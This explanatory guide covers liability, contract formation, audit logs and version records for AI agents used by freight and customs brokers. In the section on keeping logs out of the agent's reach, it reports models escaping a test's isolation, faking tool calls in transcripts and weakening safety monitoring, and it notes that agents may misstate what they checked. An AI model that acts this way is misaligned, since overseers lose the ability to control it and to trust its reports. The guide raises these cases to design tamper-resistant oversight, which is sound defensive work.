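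A plaintiff can use the same log to persuade a jury that the broker knew about the danger. If the agent flagged three recent crashes and a manager approved the carrier anyway, the plaintiff no longer has to argue that the broker should have known. Timestamps can be just as damaging if they show that a manager approved 300 carriers in 50 minutes, an average of ten seconds each, even if the manager entered reasons for the approvals.

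An agent may also write things that no careful employee would, such as that it chose a carrier because it was "$60 cheaper despite two recent crashes". A jury would probably read this as trading safety for money. The solution is to have the agent compare prices only among carriers that have already passed the safety checks. Telling it to leave the crashes out of its explanation would make the log misleading without making the choice safer.

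Strict rules carry a similar risk. If a broker bans every carrier with a crash in the past year but its managers override the ban twice a day, it creates a written record of more than 700 violations of its own policy each year. It would do better with a narrower rule that it follows, plus a short list of acceptable reasons for exceptions.

Recording less would be a mistake for brokers, because the plaintiff can often get the warnings from the regulator or the carrier, and the broker would then have nothing to show that it considered them. Lipe involved a dispute over what the broker, C.H. Robinson, knew. The plaintiffs' lawyers say the driver told both the carrier and C.H. Robinson that he was too sick to continue. C.H. Robinson says that he never contacted it, that the carrier reported he had stopped, and that it moved the delivery back four days, unaware that he had kept driving. A complete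 record of calls and messages could show which account is right.

Agents now make many of those calls. Most tracking updates need no review, but a message that a driver is ill or has been awake all night is a safety warning. If the agent records only a new arrival time and nobody reads the message, the broker has a record of a warning that it ignored. The agent should immediately send such messages to a person, who can alert the carrier, postpone the delivery, and let the carrier instruct the driver.

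## Contracts made by software: Moffatt v. Air Canada and the law on electronic agents

A freight broker's AI agent can commit the broker to a contract that no employee has read. For about 25 years, most US states have allowed software to make contracts, under a law written for automatic ordering systems. The best-known ruling on a chatbot's promises, Moffatt v. Air Canada, is more recent and concerns an airline ticket.

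### What Air Canada's chatbot promised

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims, made the airline pay for its chatbot's mistake. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, and Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved relatives. According to the chatbot's answer, a customer who had already traveled could claim the lower fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The answer linked to a page with the real policy, which ruled out claims after travel. Moffatt bought two one-way tickets at full price and applied in time, but Air Canada wouldn't pay. An airline employee later admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words".

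Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, called this "a remarkable submission" because it in effect treated the chatbot as a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. He held that the chatbot was part of the website and that the airline was responsible for everything on it. The airline also pointed out that the correct policy was elsewhere on the site. Rivers replied that it hadn't explained why customers should have to check one part of its website against another.

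The tribunal awarded Moffatt C$812.02, of which C$650.88 was damages and the rest interest and fees. The fare calculations contain two $10 addition errors, both to Moffatt's disadvantage, so the damages should have been C$670.88.

Moffatt won on negligent misrepresentation, which requires a duty of care, an untrue or misleading statement, carelessness in making it, reasonable reliance on it and a resulting loss. The tribunal didn't decide whether a chatbot can make a contract or change a company's terms, and its small-claims ruling doesn't bind the courts.

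A business customer might find the same claim harder to win. A court may expect a transport manager who buys hundreds of truckloads a year to read the contract instead of relying on a chatbot's summary. The contract may also exclude liability for such statements. Air Canada relied on its contract terms as a defense but never gave the tribunal a copy, so the case doesn't show how well that defense works.

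But a business customer often won't need to prove misrepresentation, because the agent's email is itself an offer or an acceptance. The broker then has to perform the contract or pay damages, even if it built and tested the agent carefully.

### When software can make a contract

The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act is a model statute from 1999. Every state except New York has adopted it, according to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*. Section 14 covers contracts between two "electronic agents", meaning programs that act without a person's review. In the version on the Maine Legislature's *Automated transaction* page, such a contract can form "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" the agents' actions or the terms. A contract can also form between a program and a person, such as a broker's AI agent and a shipper's employee.

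The Act treats the program as its owner's tool, and the intention to make a contract comes from how the owner programs and uses it. The drafters foresaw software that learns from experience and left courts to adapt the definition. Section 14 defeats only the argument that there was no contract because no person was involved. Whether a particular email is an offer still depends on ordinary contract law, where the test is generally what a reasonable recipient would have understood.

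Under section 15, a message generally counts as received once it enters the system the recipient uses for such messages, even if nobody has seen it. If a broker's agent makes an offer on Friday night and the shipper's acceptance arrives on Saturday, a manager who reads both on Monday is too late to withdraw the offer.

The UN Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) adopted a Model Law on Automated Contracting in July 2024 and published it with a guide for governments (UNCITRAL, 2025). The Model Law has no force until a country enacts it. Slaw's *Commonwealth Model Law on Digital Trade* describes a newer template meant to help Commonwealth countries adopt UNCITRAL's recent model laws.

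UNCITRAL's text suits AI agents better than the US Act because it expressly covers systems that may respond differently to the same input. Article 5 prevents a court from rejecting a contract solely because no person reviewed it. Under Article 7, the parties can agree on a procedure for attributing a system's actions. Otherwise, an action is attributed to whoever used the system to carry it out. An unexpected result alone does not change the attribution.

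The guide suggests considering who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefited. A broker that rents a negotiating agent from a software vendor would therefore usually be responsible for the agent's emails, though it might have a claim against the vendor.

### Who pays for a mistake

Section 10 of the US Act mainly protects a person who makes an error while dealing with someone else's program, if the program offered no chance to prevent or correct the error. It does little for the program's owner. Suppose a shipper's employee types 4,000 loads instead of 400, and the broker's agent accepts at once. The employee can undo the commitment by reporting the error promptly, following reasonable instructions about returning anything received, and taking no benefit from it. Section 14 mentions people acting for someone else, but this part of section 10 does not, so the shipper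 might have to argue that this protection covers an employee's error.

The broker can avoid that dispute by having its agent repeat the terms and wait for the employee to confirm them. If the agent itself writes 4,000, this protection doesn't apply, and the broker must rely on the contract or the general law of mistake.

Section 10 also covers companies that agree on a procedure for catching errors. If only one company follows the procedure, it can avoid the effect of an error in a message between them that the other would have caught by following it too. For example, a broker and a shipper could agree that their systems will compare the number of loads and the total price before either side commits.

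The Singapore Court of Appeal's decision in *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020) shows how hard it can be to escape a contract under the general law of mistake. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange. In April 2017 it changed some passwords but forgot to update the program that placed most of the exchange's standing offers. As those offers ran out, the exchange's software began closing two customers' positions at the best price available. That price came from another company, B2C2, whose trading software was set to quote 10 bitcoin per ether when the market was nearly empty, though the normal rate was about 0.04. In 13 trades, B2C2 received about 3,093 bitcoin for ether worth about 12 bitcoin. Quoine reversed the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

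Four of the five judges held that the contracts were valid. They found that the customers had been mistaken about how the exchange would work, not about a term of the contracts. The majority also considered whether B2C2 had knowingly exploited a mistake. Its software always gave the same output for the same input, so they examined what its programmer knew from when he wrote the code until the trades. They accepted that he had set the fallback price mainly to protect B2C2. They also noted that the traders had chosen a system with no right to review a contract before it took effect, and they refused to add that right afterward.

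The fifth judge, Jonathan Mance, would have let Quoine cancel the trades. He reasoned that any human trader would have recognized the prices as a mistake. B2C2's director had emailed Quoine the next morning about a "major Quoine database breakdown". No outsider had relied on the trades, and reversing them was easy. His approach would suit freight, where companies can often cancel a commitment before a truck moves, but a broker can't count on a court following a dissent.

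The majority's method is hard to apply to an agent built on a language model, because no programmer chooses each reply in advance. A court might look instead at what the agent's supervisor knew, since the majority also considered what the person running the program learned before the contract was formed. Suppose a broker's agent mistakenly quotes $100 instead of $1,000, and a shipper's employee notices but lets the shipper's own agent accept. The shipper would probably have trouble enforcing that price.

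A contract is harder to escape when the agent intended the written terms but chose them for mistaken reasons. The Singapore Court of Appeal discusses an English case, *Statoil v Louis Dreyfus* (2008), about demurrage, the charge for keeping a ship too long. Statoil's employee agreed to a settlement thinking that a ship had finished unloading on October 13, when it had finished on October 24. The other side noticed the mistake and said nothing, but the settlement was still binding. A freight price based on the wrong port or an old terminal fee is a similar mistake.

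### A freight negotiation by email

Suppose a shipper emails a broker's agent to ask the price of 400 truckloads a year from Chicago to Dallas. The agent replies that its current rate is about $1,000 a load, depending on availability. This is a quote in the narrow sense, because it gives the shipper information and commits neither side. If the agent had written that the broker would carry all 400 loads at $1,000 each if the shipper confirmed by Friday, it would have made an offer, and the shipper could have created a contract by replying "yes". Calling the email a quote might not have protected the broker, because a court would look at the whole message.

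The shipper answers that the broker can have the business at $980 a load if it guarantees a truck for every load, pays any waiting-time charges, accepts liability for the full value of the goods and stops working for one of the shipper's competitors. This is an offer from the shipper. If the agent replies, "That works, please send the first pickup," it has probably accepted all four conditions as well as the price, even though it mentioned none of them.

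The broker could also accept the terms without sending an email. If its booking software sends a truck for the first load at $980 while a manager is still considering them, the shipper can argue that the broker accepted by its conduct. The checkpoint therefore has to cover bookings as well as emails.

The table compares the price cut with the other terms, using hypothetical figures. The broker normally pays $830 for a truck, so at $980 a load it expects to make $60,000 a year.

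| Term | What the broker gives up | Possible cost |
|---|---|---|
| Price | $20 a load | $8,000 a year |
| Volume commitment | The right to refuse loads when trucks are expensive | $25,000, if trucks cost $1,230 for three months and the broker loses $250 on each of 100 loads |
| Waiting-time charges | The right to bill the shipper when a warehouse delays a truck | $45,000 a year, at an average of 1.5 hours a load and $75 an hour |
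| Exclusivity | A competitor's business that earns the broker $100,000 a year | $100,000 a year |
| Liability limit | A limit of $100,000 per load | An extra $250,000 if thieves take one load worth $350,000 |

The price cut costs the least of the five, and it is the only one that a check on the rate per load would catch. The waiting-time charges alone would take three-quarters of the expected profit. If there is a 3% chance that the agent wrongly agrees to pay them and a reviewer catches 60% of such errors, the review saves $810 on average on that term, well above a specialist's $150 fee.

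### Separating drafting from committing

The broker can let the agent draft any reply without letting it commit the company. The agent reads the shipper's emails, asks questions and prepares a response. A separate program with its own login sends commitments and releases bookings, but only after a person has approved the exact terms. The agent must have no other way to send an acceptance, such as a second email account.

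The software then has to recognize a commitment. In Luo and Leon-Garcia's procurement example, a control layer checks whether each outgoing message is exploratory or binding, who will receive it and whether it reveals confidential information. They warn that checks based on machine learning or language models give no absolute assurance. A check could easily miss an acceptance phrased as "That works", especially if it looks for words like "accept" or "agree".

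A simpler rule is for the software to hold every reply once the shipper has made an offer, except for a few approved ones, such as a request for the pickup address or a notice that a manager is reviewing the terms. This will hold some harmless emails, but a shipper negotiating a year's freight can usually wait an hour. The software may also fail to recognize an offer, so every negotiating email should state that the agent can't commit the broker.

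A spending limit won't catch the worst terms, such as unlimited liability and exclusivity, because the email puts no dollar amount on them. A person therefore also needs to review any change to the broker's standard wording on volume, liability, waiting time or exclusivity. The spending limit should also apply to the customer's total commitments. Twelve monthly agreements of about $33,000 would each pass a $50,000 limit, although together they commit the broker to $392,000 of freight.

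While approval is pending, the agent should tell the shipper, for example: "Our pricing manager is reviewing these terms. We have no agreement until she confirms them in writing." The message can explain which kinds of terms need approval, but it shouldn't reveal the limits of what the manager would accept, such as the broker's lowest price. Luo and Leon-Garcia point out that a procurement agent may need confidential information, such as internal price limits, to negotiate well, but must not disclose it to the other side.

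The approver should be a named person with authority to agree to those terms, with a deputy for when that person is away. A shared inbox makes it too easy for each manager to assume that another has read the contract. The approver should see the shipper's offer beside the broker's standard terms, with an estimate of what each change could cost in a year. If anyone changes the text after approval, the software should require approval again. The broker also has to check that a rejection stops the agent.

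### Whether undisclosed limits protect the broker

One objection to these controls is that a shipper can't respect a limit it doesn't know about. The law deals with this problem for human employees through apparent authority. If a company's own conduct leads an outsider to reasonably believe that an employee may agree to a deal, the company can't escape the deal by pointing to a secret limit. The employee's claim to have authority isn't enough. A broker that gives its AI agent a company email address, lets it negotiate and honors its previous deals has given shippers good reason to believe that the agent can make deals on its behalf.

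Apparent authority is less certain to apply to software, because the US Act and the Model Law treat a program as a tool, not as a legal agent. UNCITRAL's guide leaves the ordinary law of agency in place and starts from the principle that a business bears the risk of its automated system's output. A court could therefore hold the broker to the AI agent's email without applying apparent authority.

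Article 8 of the Model Law, which countries may leave out, makes a narrow exception. The shipper can't rely on the agent's action if the broker could not reasonably have expected it and the shipper knew, or should have known, that the broker didn't expect it. An undisclosed limit doesn't show what the shipper knew. It may even weaken the broker's case on the first condition, because a broker that tells its agent never to accept unlimited liability has evidently considered that the agent might do so. A log of earlier violations would weaken that case further.

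The broker has a stronger case if the terms themselves are suspicious. A shipper should probably question an agent that accepts unlimited liability for $50 million of cargo in return for a few hundred dollars. The shipper has less reason to question a promise to pay waiting-time charges, which a broker might sensibly make to win a large customer.

The objection holds for limits that exist only in the agent's instructions. It applies less to limits enforced by separate software, because a shipper can't rely on an email that the software blocked. But the software will sometimes fail to block a commitment, and the broker then needs to show that the shipper knew a person had to approve it.

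A link to the broker's terms at the bottom of an email may not be enough. The chatbot's answer linked to Air Canada's real policy, and the airline still lost. A court may expect more care from a business than from a grieving traveler, but a broker would be safer putting the notice next to the proposed terms.

Settling the matter in the main contract before the agent starts negotiating would be safer still. The contract could provide that only a confirmation with a reference number from the broker's contract system binds the broker, which is the kind of procedure Article 7 allows. The broker must then follow its own rule. If it carries 50 loads on terms only the agent agreed to, the shipper can argue that the two companies have stopped using the procedure.

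If a manager discovers an unauthorized acceptance, the broker should object immediately, because moving the first load at $980 without protest would look like approval. An early objection doesn't guarantee that the broker can get out of the contract, but a shipper that hasn't yet turned away other brokers has lost little and may agree to renegotiate.

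## Audit logs and version records: legal duties and design

When a customs broker learns that an AI agent filed the wrong tariff code, the broker has to find out what the agent read, who approved the code and which other entries contain the same mistake. US law already requires the broker to keep its records of an entry for at least five years. The European Union's AI Act will require companies to keep logs for at least six months, but only for AI systems it classes as high-risk, and most AI agents used in freight are not in that class.

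### Which logistics agents are high-risk in the EU

A system can be high-risk under the AI Act because it is a safety component of a product regulated by the laws listed in Annex I, or because it is intended for a use listed in Annex III. The most relevant of these uses for logistics is managing workers. In the wording on artificialintelligenceact.eu, this includes systems that allocate tasks "based on individual behaviour or personal traits or characteristics" and systems that monitor or evaluate workers' performance.

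The European Commission's *Employment* page gives the logistics example of scheduling software that ranks workers by punctuality, missed shifts and managers' ratings, then assigns the most important shifts to those at the top. This software is high-risk because it affects workers' pay and prospects. Software that tracks parcels and tells an employee about a wrong label or route is not high-risk, and neither is a tool that suggests busy areas to food couriers, as long as they can ignore it without penalty. By the same reasoning, an agent that gives the best loads to drivers who rarely refuse work is probably high-risk, while one that assigns each load to the nearest available truck probably isn't.

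Annex III doesn't list freight quoting, booking or tariff classification, which are decisions about shipments, not people. Whether it covers choosing a trucking company is less clear. The Commission treats a platform that ranks self-employed people for consumers looking for help with tasks as high-risk, because the ranking affects those people's access to work. A freight broker's agent that ranks self-employed drivers does something similar, although the Commission's example is about consumers. The argument that the agent is high-risk is much weaker when it selects a trucking company with 50 drivers, because the rule covers the selection of individual people.

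Adding a human checkpoint doesn't make a high-risk system exempt. The Act exempts narrow procedural or preparatory tasks, such as collecting attendance records into a monthly summary. But the Commission's draft guidelines, quoted in Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system* (2026), rule out gaining an exemption for a system "simply by adding to it a requirement for human involvement". Faegre Drinker's *Draft Commission Guidelines on High-Risk AI* adds that the exemption never applies to a listed system that profiles people, for example by automatically evaluating their reliability, as the shift scheduler does.

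According to SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act*, the Commission presented a draft of these guidelines on May 19, 2026, and even the final version will not be binding. Only the EU's Court of Justice can give a binding interpretation of the law.

Warehouse machines come under different rules. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, narrowed the definition of a safety component. Software that only improves efficiency or convenience no longer counts, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. A program that shortens a forklift's route is therefore probably not a safety component, while one that brakes for pedestrians is. The amendment also requires the Commission to write the AI requirements for machinery into the separate machinery regulation, to take effect by August 2, 2028.

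### What the AI Act requires

The Act divides duties between the provider, which develops a system and supplies it under its own name, and the deployer, which uses it. A carrier that builds its own shift scheduler is both the provider and the deployer.

| Article | Who must comply | Main duty |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Provider | Design the system to record events automatically throughout its life |
| 14 | Provider | Design the system so that people can understand its limits, resist relying on it too much, override it and stop it |
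| 19 | Provider | Keep the logs it controls for at least six months |
| 26 | Deployer | Assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor it and keep the logs it controls for at least six months |

Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs* and the European Commission's *Article 26* both state that logs must be kept for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months. Other laws, particularly on personal data, can change this period.

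Article 26 also requires the overseers to have training, authority and support. An employer must tell workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system on them. If the employer has reason to think the system presents a risk, even when used as instructed, the employer must suspend its use and inform the provider or distributor and the authorities. A carrier therefore needs a backup way to assign shifts at short notice.

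Companies may find it harder to prove that they meet the oversight duty than to describe how they meet it. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* warns that some rely on an organizational chart, but they need to show who reviews the system, what that person can decide and what triggers an intervention.

Article 12 is vague about what belongs in a log. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*, the logged events must help identify risks and substantial modifications, and help companies monitor the system. The article lists minimum fields only for remote biometric identification, such as recognizing faces in a crowd. Those fields include the time of each use and the people who verified the result. For other systems, appliedAI Institute's *Record-keeping* advises companies to decide what to log based on the system's purpose and a risk assessment.

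*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that logs of inputs, outputs, tool calls and errors are not enough to comply, because many failures come from how people delegate to and oversee a system. This is good advice for designing a log but less convincing as a reading of the law, because lawmakers expressly required a record of the people who check a system's results only for biometric identification, and could have required it for other systems too.

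None of the four articles applies yet. The rules for Annex III uses were due to start on August 2, 2026, but the July amendment moved the date to December 2, 2027. The rules for products under Annex I start on August 2, 2028.

Systems in use before the relevant date are exempt from the rules unless their design changes significantly afterward, although those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A carrier that installs a scheduler in 2026 could therefore use it for years without following these rules. To rely on this exemption, the carrier would need good records of each version to show that the design had not changed significantly. Replacing the language model might count as a significant change.

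### Records that US brokers and importers must keep

Customs brokers have the strictest duties. Part 111 of the customs regulations (eCFR) requires a broker to keep copies of all its correspondence and other records relating to its customs business. The broker must name an employee responsible for these records and be able to produce them within 30 days if the Department of Homeland Security asks. The originals, including electronic ones, must stay within US customs territory. A broker is probably breaking this rule if its only copy of an agent's log is on a software vendor's server in Ireland.

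Part 163 of the same regulations also requires importers and others involved in an entry to keep records. Its definition of a record includes electronic data and the computer programs needed to retrieve the data in a usable form. It doesn't mention AI agents, but a log of how an agent chose a tariff code is electronic data about the entry, so the safe course is to keep the log as long as the entry records. An importer that negligently fails to produce a required entry record can face a penalty of up to $10,000 or 40% of the goods' appraised value, whichever is less.

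49 CFR 371.3 has long required freight brokers to keep a record of each transaction. The record lists the shipper, the trucking company and its registration number, the bill of lading number, the broker's pay and the freight charges. The shipper and the trucking company have a right to see it. The rule doesn't require the broker to record why it chose that trucking company, although the broker may need to explain the choice in court many years later.

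| Record | Who keeps it | Minimum period |
|---|---|---|
| Customs entry records | Customs broker and importer | Generally 5 years from entry; packing lists, 60 days after the release period |
| Client's power of attorney | Customs broker | Until revoked, then 5 years, or 5 years after the client stops being active if that is later |
| Freight transaction record | Freight broker | 3 years |
| Logs of a high-risk AI system in the EU | Provider and deployer | 6 months, once the rules apply |

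A customs broker may not destroy records that the government is seeking, or that the broker has reasonable grounds to believe it may seek. Software that automatically deletes old logs should therefore let the broker place a hold on an entry, a client or a product.

### A log for one customs entry

Suppose an importer brings in 10,000 T-shirts worth $40,000. The invoice describes them as cotton, but the supplier's specification sheet says 60% polyester. A blended T-shirt takes the tariff code of the fiber that makes up most of its weight. The duty is $6,600 at the 16.5% cotton rate and $12,800 at the 32% polyester rate. The table shows what a useful log might contain.

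| Field | Contents for this entry |
|---|---|
| Inputs | Invoice, packing list and specification sheet, each with a document number and a digital fingerprint |
| Tool calls | Document scan; tariff lookup; search for past entries of the same product, which failed |
| Proposed action | File under 6109.10.00 (cotton), duty $6,600 |
| Rule triggered | Invoice and specification sheet disagree about the material |
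| What the reviewer saw | Both possible codes, the invoice line and page 1 of the specification sheet |
| Decision | Change to 6109.90.10 (man-made fibers), duty $12,800 |
| Reason | "Specification sheet shows 60% polyester" |
| Executed effect | CBP accepted the entry under 6109.90.10 |
| Time | Proposed 10:31; opened by reviewer 10:40; decided 10:44; accepted 10:46 |
| Identity | The agent's own login and version number; the name of the licensed broker |

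The log should record failed tool calls as well as successful ones. In this example, the search for past entries failed, so the agent didn't retrieve last year's entry, in which a broker had classified the same shirt as polyester. If the log omitted the failed search, an investigator might assume that the agent had found the old entry and ignored it.

The log must record what the reviewer's screen showed. If the screen showed only the first page of the specification sheet and the fiber content was on the second, the reviewer approved the tariff code without the relevant fact. A log that only lists the sheet as an input would make any error look like the reviewer's fault. Recording when each review started and ended also helps show whether the reviewer had time to check the documents, since nobody can compare two of them in three seconds.

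The log should take its record of what was executed from CBP's response, not from the agent or the approval screen, because a recorded decision doesn't prove that the software carried it out.

The agent also needs its own login. If it files entries under an employee's account, the log won't show whether the agent or the employee took each action.

Kainan and Hershman, of the software company JFrog, propose a similar record for coding agents in *Agentic process evidence* (2026). Their design links every agent session to the result it affected, usually a code change. A customs broker could use the entry number the same way to link the agent that read the invoice, the agent that chose the tariff code and the person who approved it. The entry number may not exist when the first agent starts work, so the software has to use a temporary number and link the two later.

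Kainan and Hershman's design leaves some of the most useful fields optional, including those for the language model, the tools and the human reviewers. That flexibility may suit software companies with many different coding tools. A customs broker should make all three mandatory, and record "no reviewer" when nobody checked the entry.

The log should also record actions that the software blocked. The runtime that Fatouros and colleagues designed for security teams logs each refusal along with the rule the agent would have broken. If an agent tries to file without approval 40 times in a day, the broker needs to know, even if the software stopped every attempt.

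### How a hash chain reveals changes

An ordinary log is a file or database that someone with the right password can edit. A hash chain makes edits detectable. A hash function turns any data into a short fingerprint, and even a small change in the data produces a different one. In a hash chain, each fingerprint depends on the one before it:

*h*(*i*) = *H*(*h*(*i* − 1), *e*(*i*)).

Here *e*(*i*) is the *i*th log entry, *h*(*i*) is its hash and *H* is the hash function. For example, suppose each entry is a number, the starting hash is 0, and *H* multiplies the previous hash by 31, adds the new entry and keeps the last three digits.

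| Log entry | Event | Number | Calculation | Hash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Agent proposes a 16.5% duty | 165 | 31 × 0 + 165 = 165 | 165 |
| 2 | Broker changes it to 32.0% | 320 | 31 × 165 + 320 = 5,435 | 435 |
| 3 | Importer pays $12,800 (128 hundreds) | 128 | 31 × 435 + 128 = 13,613 | 613 |

Suppose someone later changes the second log entry to 16.5%. Its hash should now be 280 (31 × 165 + 165 = 5,280), but the log still shows 435. If the editor replaces 435 with 280, the third hash should become 808, but the log still shows 613. To hide one edit, the editor has to recalculate the hash of the changed entry and every hash after it.

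Someone with full access to the log can do that. The new chain of 165, 280 and 808 is consistent, so only a copy of the original 613 stored elsewhere would reveal the change.

Deleting the newest log entry is even easier. If someone removes the third of three entries, the first two still have correct hashes, and nothing in the log shows that a third existed. Removing only the second is harder because the third entry's hash no longer fits. The company should therefore regularly send the latest hash and the number of entries to a place that the log's administrators can't change, such as an outside auditor's system.

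Anything logged since the last copy can still be tampered with. If a carrier handled UPS's 112,000 packages a day at a steady rate and copied the hash once an hour, someone could delete the records of up to about 4,700 packages without a trace. Copying the hash every minute would cut this to about 78.

The function in the example is too weak for real use, because changing 320 to 1,320 would leave the hash at 435. Companies use functions such as SHA-256, for which nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same hash. When the retention period ends, the company can delete the oldest log entries and keep the hash of the last deleted entry as the new starting point.

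A hash chain can't show whether a log entry was true when the software wrote it. If the software records that a broker read the specification sheet when nobody opened it, the chain will preserve the false statement. Digital signatures have the same weakness. As Kainan and Hershman explain, a valid signature shows who produced a record and that nobody has altered it, but not that the record is complete or correct.

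### Keeping the log out of the agent's reach

An agent's explanation of its decision is weak evidence, because it is more text from the model that may have made the mistake. The agent might write that it checked the specification sheet to confirm that the shirts were cotton when it never opened the sheet. A separate record of its tool calls would show this. Even if the agent did open the sheet, its explanation wouldn't prove that the sheet affected its decision. The explanation can help an investigator decide where to look first, but it shouldn't be the only support for a conclusion.

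An agent's session transcript may be unreliable too. Kainan and Hershman describe a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI models escaped the isolation of a security test and broke into another company's systems. Independent reviewers found faked tool calls in roughly 7% of the transcripts they evaluated. In October, OpenAI also reported that some of its agents had weakened the company's safety monitoring. Customs work is very different from a test of hacking skills, but a broker loses little by assuming that an agent might interfere with its log.

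The safest place to record an agent's actions is a separate program that every tool call has to pass through. When the agent looks up a tariff code or files an entry, this program carries out the request and logs both the request and the result. The agent never has the log's password. The program should be able to add to the log but not change or delete anything in it, and different people should administer the log and run the agent.

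An agent with another route, such as a direct connection to the filing system, can still act without leaving a record. The broker can catch some of these actions by comparing the log each night with CBP's list of accepted entries. Any entry on the list that is missing from the log needs an explanation.

Kainan and Hershman suggest a stricter rule, which would block any software release whose record is missing or fails verification. A customs broker could likewise refuse to file an entry until the log has stored its approval. But a fault in the log would then stop all filing, and goods held at the port run up storage charges. The broker would need a backup log or a procedure for filing by hand.

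### What belongs in a version record

A version record shows which software, rules and data the agent was using when it acted. The agent's name alone isn't enough, because a change to any of the components below could change the result.

| Component | What to record | How a change could affect the T-shirts |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The exact dated version that answered, and its settings | A new model may read "cotton-rich" differently |
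| Instructions | The full text | A new sentence may tell the agent to trust invoices over specification sheets |
| Tools | The name and version of each one | An updated scanner may miss the fiber content |
| Review policy | The rules for flags and approvals | A higher threshold may let the entry go through without review |
| Tariff schedule | The edition and duty notices loaded at the time of filing | The duty rate may have changed overnight |

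Recording the model's version needs particular care because a company may request a model by a general name, and the supplier then chooses which dated version to run. Kainan and Hershman's format has separate fields for the model requested and the model used. Without the second field, a broker may not know that the model behind its agent has changed.

The software can number each combination of components and record that number in every log entry. Suppose a broker loads a faulty tariff table on Monday and discovers the problem on Wednesday, after filing 2,000 customs entries. If the version record shows that only 340 of them used the faulty table, checking those at 20 minutes each takes about 113 hours, compared with about 667 hours for all 2,000.

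### Staged release and rollback

A broker should switch its entries to a new version gradually. It can first run the new version on recent entries without filing anything, then let it handle a small share of live entries, and increase the share if the results are good.

Comparing two versions takes less work than measuring the error rate of either one. Suppose the broker runs both on the same 1,000 entries and they choose different codes for 40. A licensed broker needs to check only those 40, because wherever the versions agree, they are either both right or both wrong. Say the old version is right on 25, the new one is right on 10, and both are wrong on 5. The new version has added 25 errors and fixed 10, so its error rate is 1.5 percentage points higher. If the versions were equally good, a gap this large would occur about 2% of the time. The check takes about 13 hours, compared with 333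 for all 1,000 entries. It misses entries where both versions choose the same wrong code, so the broker still needs to sample entries on which they agree.

If a new version turns out to be worse, the broker should roll back only the faulty component. Restoring everything from last week would also restore last week's tariff table, and the agent would charge old duty rates. The components may also depend on each other. For example, an old set of instructions may mention a tool that no longer exists, so the broker should test the combination before using it.

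Rollback may be impossible if the supplier has withdrawn the old model. A broker that rents its model should find out how long each version will remain available and keep enough staff to handle urgent entries without the model. Rolling back also doesn't correct entries the agent has already filed, so the broker has to use the version record to find them and correct them with CBP.

### Why a rerun may not reproduce a decision

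Rerunning an agent on the same invoice to investigate a mistake may well produce a different code, because language models usually generate text partly at random. Turning off this randomness doesn't guarantee the same answer. Servers process requests in groups of different sizes, which can cause tiny rounding differences that change the output when two options are almost equally likely.

The information available to the agent may also have changed. For example, the supplier may have corrected its product page, or CBP may have issued a new ruling. An investigator who reruns the agent should give it the tool results stored in the log instead of letting it look everything up again. This is another reason to keep the documents themselves, or at least copies that won't change.

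Even a careful rerun shows only what the agent tends to do. If a mistake happens in 5% of runs, there is a 36% chance that it won't appear in 20 reruns (0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36), so 20 correct answers are poor evidence that the agent wasn't at fault.

Reruns are more useful for finding causes. The investigator can change the specification sheet from polyester to cotton and run the agent 20 times with each version. If the code it picks hardly changes, the agent is probably ignoring the sheet, whatever it wrote in its explanation.

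Ordinary software is easier to replay. The rule that compares the invoice with the specification sheet should always give the same result from the same inputs, and so should the duty calculation. If either doesn't, the record is incomplete or someone has changed it.

### Personal data, trade secrets and storage

Detailed logs contain a lot of personal information, including drivers' phone numbers and how long each reviewer spends on an entry. A company that collects this information to investigate mistakes may be tempted to use it to rank its staff. In the EU, an AI system that evaluates reviewers' performance from the log would fall under the Act's rules on managing workers.

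Data protection law may require a company to delete personal information before the rest of the log expires. Deleting it from a hash chain would break the chain, so the company can keep the personal information in a separate database and put only its hash in the log. There are few enough possible phone numbers that someone could hash them all and find the match, so the software should add a long random number before hashing. Once the company deletes the phone number and the random number, no one can use the hash to recover the phone number, and the chain remains intact.

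Logs can also expose trade secrets, such as a client's suppliers and the prices it pays. Under part 111, a customs broker must keep clients' records confidential and generally needs written authorization to disclose them to anyone except the client, the company that guarantees the client's duty payments or the government. A broker that wants an outside company to store or analyze its logs should get that authorization first, or encrypt the logs so the outside company can't read them.

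If someone breaks into the records, the broker must notify CBP within 72 hours and list any importer identification numbers it knows were compromised. A log that copies every document would make such a breach worse. Where feasible, Fatouros and colleagues store references to sensitive evidence instead of copying it. A reference is useless if the document disappears first, so the company has to keep both for the same period.

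Storing the logs is cheap. Suppose a carrier logs 112,000 packages a day at 200 kilobytes each. After five years the log would hold about 41 terabytes and cost roughly $820 a month to store, at a hypothetical monthly price of two cents per gigabyte. If the log also held a new five-megabyte copy of the scanned documents for every package, the bill would be about $21,000 a month. Storing each document once and referring to it in the log avoids most of the extra cost.

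### Logs that nobody reads

IAPP reports that most mid-sized companies have retention policies but often can't prove that these cover their AI systems, or that anyone knows how to retrieve the logs. A company may discover this only when an official asks for a record.

A monthly drill would reveal the problem earlier. Someone outside the team that runs the agent picks ten old customs entries at random. For each one, that person finds the documents, the version, the reviewer and CBP's response, and checks the hashes against the outside copy. If this takes three days, the company can fix the log before it receives a request that it must answer within 30 days.

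Software can do most of the routine reading. It can flag entries where the filed code differs from the approved one, approvals that took only a few seconds, and versions that nobody tested. A person then needs to check only the flagged cases and a small random sample of the rest.

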